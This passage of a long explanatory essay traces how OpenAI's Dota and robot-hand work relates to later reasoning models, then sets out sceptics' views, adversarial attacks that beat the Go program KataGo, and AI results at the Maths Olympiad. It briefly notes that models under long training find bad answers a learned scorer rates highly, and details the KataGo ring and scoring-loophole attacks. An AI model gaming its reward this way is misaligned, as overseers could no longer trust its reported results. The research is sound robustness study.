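OG had agreed to a restricted game. The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units. When OpenAI tried to add more heroes, going from 5 to 18 barely slowed training, but with 25 the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players on the new heroes and wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the match. OpenAI thought it could solve the problem, but it retired the program from competition after the match, so nobody knows how much computation the full game would have needed.

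Another experiment complicates the lesson about scale. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch using the final design. It took about a fifth of the computation to train and beat the champion program in more than 98% of games. A fifth was still an enormous amount for the time, but the saving came from ten months of human work on the software, the reward and the settings, during which the team modified the running network more than twenty times.

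For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program. Berner and colleagues held the event because one match against champions couldn't show whether the program would cope with unusual play. It coped with nearly all of it, winning 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human side abandoned the game, often because it was losing. Without those games, the program's win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

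The program also played passably alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. This was generalization, but within the same game. TechTalks (2019) quoted the researcher Stephen Merity, who objected that human professionals adapt when an update changes a hero's abilities at short notice, while OpenAI Five was less flexible. OpenAI moved the program to a new version of the game eight days before the OG match, but only through further training.

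Berner and colleagues ended by proposing that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided that a computer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. This claim was much narrower than the one OpenAI had made in 2018, and very little work outside games meets its conditions.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's best evidence that its Dota work was useful elsewhere was a human-like robot hand that learned to turn a block to a requested position. OpenAI trained the hand with Rapid, the same system it had built to run PPO on thousands of machines. All the training took place in a simulator. Real hands and blocks never behave exactly like simulated ones, so the team randomly varied properties such as friction and weight. A network that could handle all the variations could also handle the real hand. The Dota team similarly randomized its heroes'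 health and speed.

The hand showed that one algorithm and one training system could solve two very different problems, which is good evidence for a general method. It was not evidence of transfer from the game, because OpenAI trained a new network for the hand that had never played Dota. The task also had a simulator and an automatic score, the distance between the block's position and the requested one. OpenAI acknowledged that its algorithms needed an amount of experience that "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", but offered the hand as a sign that this limitation might be less serious than it sounded.

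In October 2019 OpenAI reported that its robot hand could carry out a full solution of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded in 60% of attempts from moderately difficult starting positions and 20% from the hardest. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only the finger movements. Sutskever had predicted in 2017 that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that the company could make faster progress in fields with plentiful data.

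### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

A month before the OG match, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published the best-known argument for the same view, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the improvement levels off. Meanwhile computers get cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

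He gave four examples. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs built on an understanding of chess. The same happened twenty years later in Go, with the addition of self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat models of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

All four fields in Sutton's history have a clear score. A game has a winner, a program's transcript of speech can be checked against a correct one, and its label for a photograph can be compared with a person's. Search and learning both need a score to optimize. Sutton's history supports the claim that computation beats built-in knowledge when researchers have a good score, but it can't show what happens when they have none. The pattern isn't universal even among scored problems, since AlphaFold 2's designers succeeded partly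 by adding knowledge about proteins.

But OpenAI's next big success did fit the lesson. Predicting the next word of a text is also easy to score automatically, because the text contains the answer. A model can train on almost everything people have written.

### From Dota to language models

OpenAI was learning about scale from text at the same time as from Dota. In the 2017 Y Combinator interview, Brockman described a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Without being taught to, it had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and did so better than any earlier system. A slightly smaller network did not have this ability. In June 2018, the month it announced its five-player Dota program, OpenAI also published the first GPT, a language model trained on thousands of books and then on specific tasks. Brockman (2018), in *OpenAI and the path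 toward safe AGI*, credited the robot hand, Dota and the language results to simple ideas combined with a lot of computation.

Dota had a more direct influence on OpenAI's finances. The company says its progress on the game in 2017 showed that it would need far more computation than it had planned for, and eventually billions of dollars. It had a legal interest in saying so, since Musk was suing over its change from a pure non-profit. But emails from the time support the main point. In June 2017 Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months and used Dota to explain why. When the program won its one-against-one matches in August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

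Microsoft was harder to convince. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Sam Altman, another co-founder, soon asked the company for computing worth about $300 million at list prices for the five-player game, and predicted that it would lead to major breakthroughs in AI. Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was close. Another executive called the deal a non-starter because it would lose the company about $150 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after both OpenAI Five's victory and GPT-2, so the timing doesn't show which of the two led it to invest.

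By 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, text had become its main route to general systems. Reinforcement learning returned in a supporting role. For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a language model on human preferences using PPO, the algorithm it had used to train OpenAI Five. The reward now came from a second model that predicted which replies people would like, rather than from a verifier.

### The return of reinforcement learning

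GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject, but not reliably. According to Summify's summary of an interview with Brockman, this is why OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Brockman drew a parallel with Dota, saying that a model should be able to test its ideas, get feedback and improve.

The result was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Reinforcement learning had taught it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, notice mistakes and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Prometheus Root's *Jakub Pachocki* gives o1's rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces as 1673. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the training method.

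In January 2025, DeepSeek published its own method, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward the model for matching the answer key in mathematics, passing tests in programming and, in both, placing its reasoning between set markers. It did not use a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because during long training a model tends to find bad answers that such a network scores highly.

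This run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that reached 77.9% on the AIME. Nobody had told the model to reason at length, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check and revise its work. It also mixed languages and was often hard to read, so DeepSeek added further training stages, including examples of readable reasoning, to build the final DeepSeek-R1. That model scored 79.8% on the AIME and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,029, ahead of about 96% of human competitors.

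### The people who moved from games to reasoning

Several people worked on both kinds of system. Jakub Pachocki had been a competitive programmer, and Buteau's *Lessons from Jakub Pachocki* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo forced him to re-evaluate deep learning. He helped lead the Dota project, where the team kept increasing the scale and expected to hit a barrier, but, in his words, "it didn't fail". He later led the development of GPT-4, pressed OpenAI to work on models that reason in many steps, and became its chief scientist in 2024. By 2026, he was discussing mathematics and physics benchmarks as proxies for general intelligence, and how to extend reinforcement learning beyond domains that are easy to verify, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Sidor also came from the Dota project and is now a senior researcher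 at OpenAI.

Noam Brown's work on poker showed the value of more computation at the moment of decision. He had built programs that beat top professionals, and has said that letting one program think for about 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. He then worked on the negotiation game Diplomacy before joining OpenAI, where he shares credit for o1, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). That model used both more computation when answering and more training, which Dota had shown to be valuable.

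Ashvin Nair shared this experience but reached a different conclusion. He interned at OpenAI in the Dota period and later worked on o1 and its successor, o3. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he says that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize beyond the kinds of task a model trains on. He also recalls that the reasoning team had looked forward to gold-medal performance in the International Olympiad in Informatics, but that reaching it somehow didn't change the world.

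### How much of the breadth came from games?

Four systems help to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of text:

| System | Starting point | Reward in reinforcement learning | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Random network | Winning, plus measures such as kills and money | Play one restricted game at champion level |
| Robot hand (2018) | Random network | Closeness to the requested position | Turn a block |
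| GPT-3 (2020) | Text prediction | None | Many language tasks, unreliably |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Text prediction | Correct answers in a set format | Many language tasks, with much better mathematics and programming |

Of the four systems, only the two that had learned from text were broad. GPT-3 was broad without any reinforcement learning. The systems differ in size, age and design, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the breadth came mainly from text.

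Another reason the Dota recipe could not have produced o1 by itself is that it needs early successes to learn from. A random player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, but a random network writing text will almost never solve a contest problem. DeepSeek's base model, by contrast, could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems. The quality of the starting model also mattered. DeepSeek tried the same kind of training on two much smaller models and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because their answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

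OpenAI's plans from 2017 are further evidence of this view. In July, Sutskever listed the ideas still missing for AGI, and the first was how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation", perhaps within six to eight years. He also expected AI to prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming contests by 2020. AI did both several years later than that, with models that had first been trained on a large part of the internet.

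The games still contributed a good deal. PPO carried over to language models almost unchanged, and GRPO is a modified version of it. The Dota team learned to run one training job on thousands of machines for months, and some members applied that experience to language models. The belief in scale is harder to credit to Dota, because OpenAI had other reasons for it. Sutskever had co-written the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network that owed its success in image recognition largely to faster hardware, and the Amazon reviews experiment came before the first Dota victory. Dota probably strengthened the belief and made it easier to act on. Of the three foundations for AGI that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, names in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, only reasoning has a clear link to the games. The other two are the Transformer (the network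 design behind GPT) and large-scale pretraining on text.

OpenAI's leaders now disagree with one of its founders about how far this combination will go. Brockman says in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* that it is settled that GPT reasoning models will reach AGI. Sutskever, who left in 2024 to start his own company, thinks scaling drove progress from about 2020 to 2025 and that new research must follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

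OpenAI has come close to building the single AI its founders imagined in 2015, which would see the pixels on a screen, use a keyboard and mouse, and help with any task a person can do on a computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the company's 2026 model, Astra, has crossed the threshold for using computers this way. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, but Brockman wouldn't discuss its design, so outsiders can't tell how much of this skill came from practice on scored tasks and how much from its initial training data.

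## The sceptics' view: a win shows mastery of the scored problem

OpenAI described its Dota 2 program as "a step towards advanced AI systems" that could handle the complexity of the real world. This description assumes that progress in the game is also progress towards general intelligence. The oldest sceptical argument is that a win gives no reason to believe this.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

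The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI research in 1965, when its best programs proved simple theorems and played weak chess. He took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and used it for researchers' belief that all their work lay on one continuous path to AI, which made even a trivial advance look like progress, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

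Dreyfus argued that nobody can call something a first step without assuming a last one. Early success shows only that the early tasks were manageable, and later tasks may contain a serious obstacle that the early ones didn't. He thought the obstacle was common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. Chess needs very little of it because the rules state everything that matters, so even perfect chess would give us no evidence of how hard common sense is. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, he advised researchers in 1965 to aim for a partnership in which computers handled formally structured work, which is roughly the kind of work for which verifiers exist.

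AI researchers reacted badly to this. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had also scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one from MIT. The ping-pong claim lasted longer, but in 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that beat every beginner it played.

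These failures hurt Dreyfus's credibility as a forecaster more than his argument, which is about what anyone can justifiably conclude from a win. Mitchell cites claims of the kind he objected to, that Deep Blue was the first step of an AI revolution and that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. The claim about GPT-3 has held up well, since its successors share its basic design and do far more, while Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge led to almost no further progress. However, GPT-3 could already do many different things, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

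### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies, starting with the first-step fallacy. The second is the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is easy for people but requires acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking. Perception and movement evolved over a very long time, so people use them without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. If problems are ranked by human effort, Go will therefore be near the top and walking down a crowded pavement near the bottom, and a laboratory that picks its challenges from the top may learn little about the rest.

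Her third fallacy concerns the words researchers use. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Mitchell sees the same habit in David Silver's remark that AlphaGo "thought it would win" a game, and in the names of benchmarks. Machines had exceeded human scores on tests of "reading comprehension", for example, but many such tests let a system find the right answer from statistical quirks in the questions. The fourth fallacy is to treat intelligence as something that happens only in the brain. If Mitchell is right that the body matters too, board games leave out a large part of intelligence.

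Some of her examples are out of date. She opened with the driverless cars that companies had promised for 2020, and she named conversation among the hardest things for machines. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in American cities, and language models are best known for holding conversations. She was too pessimistic about the pace of progress, or at least could easily have made her readers so. But the ability to converse came from training on text and, as her account of the second fallacy would lead one to expect, mastery of Go did not produce it.

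### Watson goes to hospital

IBM tried to move directly from a win on a scored problem to open-ended work. In February 2011 its Watson system won a two-game *Jeopardy!* match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence score was high enough. IBM's engineers could tune these steps on thousands of old questions with known answers.

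IBM presented Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and Mitchell quotes an executive who said it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The executive's claim is a good example of her third fallacy. Watson could process the texts, but the important question was whether it could do what a doctor does after reading them.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center started building a cancer adviser with IBM's Watson in 2012. By the time University of Texas System auditors reported in 2016, the centre had spent more than $62 million and put the project on hold, and had not used the system to treat patients. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and gave no opinion on how well the technology worked. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained a separate product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect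 treatment advice from that product, and that the doctors had trained it on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

Some hospitals had better results. In a study of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore, Watson's recommendations agreed with the specialists' 93% of the time. Agreement was lower for some other cancers and countries, partly because treatment guidelines differ. Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence than a check against known correct answers. It doesn't show that patients live longer, and when Watson and the doctors disagreed, nobody could quickly find out who was right.

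In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build its health business. Much of what it sold came from those acquisitions and had little to do with the quiz program, so the price is better evidence about IBM's strategy than about the technology.

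IBM badly misjudged what Watson's spectacular win meant, despite having every incentive to judge it correctly. That is true even though a defender of the laboratories could fairly say that Watson was never a general system, and that its failure is weak evidence about language models that can discuss almost any medical question. Incompatible hospital records would also have obstructed a better product.

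### Chollet: skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, explained why people so readily mistake a program's skill for intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn something else. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human, but a program may have acquired the skill by another route. Chollet used this difference to answer AI researchers' complaint about the "AI effect", that whenever a computer masters something, critics say it wasn't real thinking. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence belonged to the engineers and the program is its product.

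Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of practice, as OpenAI did with its 45,000 years of Dota. He imagines a table that pairs game situations with good actions and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well but would be useless at everything else.

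The table is a less convincing picture of AlphaZero, because Go has far too many positions for any amount of practice to fill it. AlphaZero must have learned patterns that hold in positions it never saw. Chollet would call this local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a known task, but he wants to measure how well a system copes with tasks that neither it nor its developers anticipated.

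He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalize. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the possible courses of training. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that a system would still have to work out, given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that succeeds on the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution already present at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, and the total can exceed 1 for a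 slow learner because it needs the same information repeatedly.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 1.1, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The first is four times as intelligent on this task, although the two would draw if they played each other. If the developers had built in the whole solution, the difficulty and the score would both be zero.

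Nobody can calculate these numbers for AlphaZero, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no algorithm can find in general. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge to see which needs less practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, questions the definition even as an ideal. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it.

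Some of Chollet's evidence was weaker than it looked. Fewer than one team in a hundred beat OpenAI Five even once, although he wrote that ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably within days. He also wrote that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but AlphaTensor provided one three years later.

Laboratories can answer that training data can supply breadth too, which is a better reply than either of these corrections. Training on text gives a language model a vast amount of prior knowledge, which covers a large share of the tasks people care about. By Chollet's measure, this makes the model less intelligent than its performance suggests. But a customer who needs a contract checked has no reason to mind, and Chollet says that performance is the right measure when the task is the end goal. His objection then applies mainly to tasks that the training did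 not cover, including research that goes beyond what anyone has written down.

### What happened to the ARC tests

Chollet did more than most sceptics to say what would change his mind. His paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A test-taker sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the sort of knowledge psychologists think people are born with: objects persist, agents have goals, small numbers can be added, shapes have insides and outsides. Chollet kept some puzzles secret because he wanted a benchmark to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

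For five years language models did very badly on ARC. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with roughly 172 times as much computation. Chollet acknowledged a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In 2019 he had compared deep learning models to a lookup table, but allowed that later methods might generalize better. o3 was a large step in that direction. But OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so some of the score may have come from practice.

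Chollet denied that o3 had reached general intelligence, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He described ARC as a research tool, not a decisive test. The leading models at first scored in the low single digits on a harder version released in March 2025, but by the end of that year the best systems solved more than half of it. For the third version, he and his colleagues switched to small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. He thinks general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

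This standard is consistent with his definition, which was always about new tasks. It also means that no single score can prove him wrong, which laboratories can reasonably find frustrating. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A program can check an ARC answer instantly, and a laboratory can generate as many similar puzzles as it likes, so success at ARC could be one more win on a scored problem.

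### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The sceptics' most striking experiment was in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which stayed fixed during the training. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

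The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo, playing without any search, to pass while a few of the adversary's stray stones stood in KataGo's territory. Under the rules for computer Go, those stones cancelled the territory and KataGo lost. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

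The adversary beats a program that beats professionals, but it is not good at Go, since it loses to amateurs. A human expert could learn the ring strategy and use it without a computer's help to defeat several superhuman programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt among the vulnerable programs.

KataGo's trouble probably came from learning by self-play, as the score it trained on was sound. A program that learns this way meets only opponents that play as it does, so it may never face a position that exposes a flaw they share. OpenAI's early Dota program had lost to Pajkatt for much the same reason.

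Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker, the attacker learned to beat the new KataGo, and so on. Each repair worked against the attackers it had trained on. The researchers then trained new ones:

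| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (version of December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more attack positions (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |

The last row, from the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*, shows that the arms race helped somewhat, but the attacker from its final round still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The third repair was a new program built on a different type of network, and the same attack beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players can hardly tell these variations apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn each one more or less separately. Another attack was of a new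 kind and tricked KataGo into giving away two stones.

KataGo is still a strong player. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat it by two games to one in 2026, but Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he was given a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with it on even terms. A laboratory can reply that people have blind spots too, and that a drug-discovery program has no opponent searching for its errors. That is a good answer where mistakes are rare and somebody checks the output, but it is less reassuring for a system that must act safely among people who want to exploit it. The experiment also narrows what the sceptics can mean by "mastery of the scored problem" to winning nearly all the games that normally occur.

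### Accepting rapid progress

Some sceptics now agree with the labs about the speed of progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also complain about resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. But they disagree with many AI company leaders about what this progress will lead to. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the three writers want to know how to make trials faster.

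In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but much worse in hospitals. A critic's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions adopt technology slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. That objection is harder to make against the 2026 essay.

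Kapoor and colleagues' central claim about capability is that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. For evidence on open-ended tasks, they rely on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data.

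Two rejected papers can show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and their own public position in the debate, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

They also concede to the laboratories that making existing AI systems faster and cheaper is a verifiable task, and they expect quick progress on it. But they doubt that progress on such tasks can make AI research as a whole explosively faster, because the slowest part limits the overall speed. If half of the work were verifiable and AI did it a hundred times faster, while the other half took as long as before, research would take 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original time, making it about twice as fast. If the verifiable part were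 99% of the work, the same improvement would make research about 50 times faster.

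## Was mathematics won by general models or by mathematical systems?

KataGo, OpenAI Five and Watson each did one thing, so sceptics could easily call their wins narrow. That is harder to say of mathematics, because AI reached medal scores at the same contest by two different routes. In 2024 Google DeepMind used systems that could only prove theorems. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher with language models, and sixteen months later another language model helped prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics.

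The contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held every year for school students. They attempt six problems over two days, and graders award up to seven points for each proof.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language tended to include plausible but wrong steps. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which rejects any invalid step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. The unfinished proof replaces AlphaZero's board position, a step in Lean replaces a move, and Lean's check of the proof replaces the result of the game.

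Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so AlphaProof couldn't practice through self-play, and people had written too few Lean proofs to train on. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, and Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper gives a total of 80 million formal statements.

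For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof. Whenever Lean accepted one, training made the steps in it more likely, which helped the system with harder statements. This method tolerates bad translations, as long as the resulting statements are precise. If the translator turned "the sum of two odd numbers is even" into "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", AlphaProof could disprove the false statement and Lean could check the disproof just as reliably.

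AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, so DeepMind was still, in Chollet's terms, "buying" skill. The system made up variations on a contest problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from them until it found a full solution.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Its predecessor, which Trinh, Wu and He (2024) introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, had learned from millions of artificial theorems. In both versions, a logical engine deduces what it can from the known facts, and when it gets stuck, a language model suggests a point or line to add to the figure. On the 2024 geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E that made angle AEB a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the system finished the proof within 19 seconds.

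Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get four and a half hours for three.

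This is strong evidence for a general method, because AlphaZero's way of learning carried over from board games to proofs once Lean could check them. But neither of the two systems was general. Nature Asia notes that even within mathematics, AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model read the official problem statements of the International Math Olympiad and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It had the same time limit as the students and no internet access or other tools, according to the researchers' announcements, reproduced in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports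 that only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better.

OpenAI hadn't officially entered, and it hired the three former IMO medallists who marked its proofs. Google DeepMind had entered, and the IMO certified its model Gemini Deep Think's result, also 35, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's choice of graders would be a serious weakness if its result stood alone, but OpenAI published the proofs, and Google DeepMind's model got the same score under official marking.

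| System | Working time | Who marked the proofs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Up to three days for a problem | Two prominent mathematicians | 28 |
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO graders | 35 |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 (2026) | A deadline set for AI entrants | IMO organizers | 42 |

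Problem 6 was again in combinatorics. Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI project, thought such problems often need a leap of insight, while models were better at long series of small steps. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the problem rather than inventing a false proof, and Wei considered this an early sign of progress.

A year later, the weakness was gone. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, had achieved the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that only seven of the 666 students in Shanghai did as well. It also describes an informal test by the investor Deedy Das in which four more models got full marks, including general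 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from Axiom Math, which specializes in mathematics. Because both general and specialized models now get full marks, the IMO can no longer show which approach is better.

### OpenAI's claim about "hard-to-verify" tasks

OpenAI's researchers cared more about how their model had won than about the medal. Alexander Wei (not Jason Wei, who drew up the five properties of easily verified tasks) wrote that they had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using computation while answering. Noam Brown contrasted the model with AI for Go, Dota, poker and Diplomacy, where researchers would spend years getting a system to master one game. He then claimed, more boldly, that new techniques had made language models "a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks". A program can instantly check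 an AIME answer, which is a whole number below 1,000, but an IMO proof runs to several pages, and Brown said that experts need hours to grade one.

Grading had looked like a serious obstacle. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. At an hour per proof, an expert would need more than 2,500 working years to grade as many answers as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. OpenAI must have found a less laborious way to grade proofs or a way to learn from far fewer grades. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, told Scientific American that the team's general-purpose contributions included "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", but she didn't explain how.

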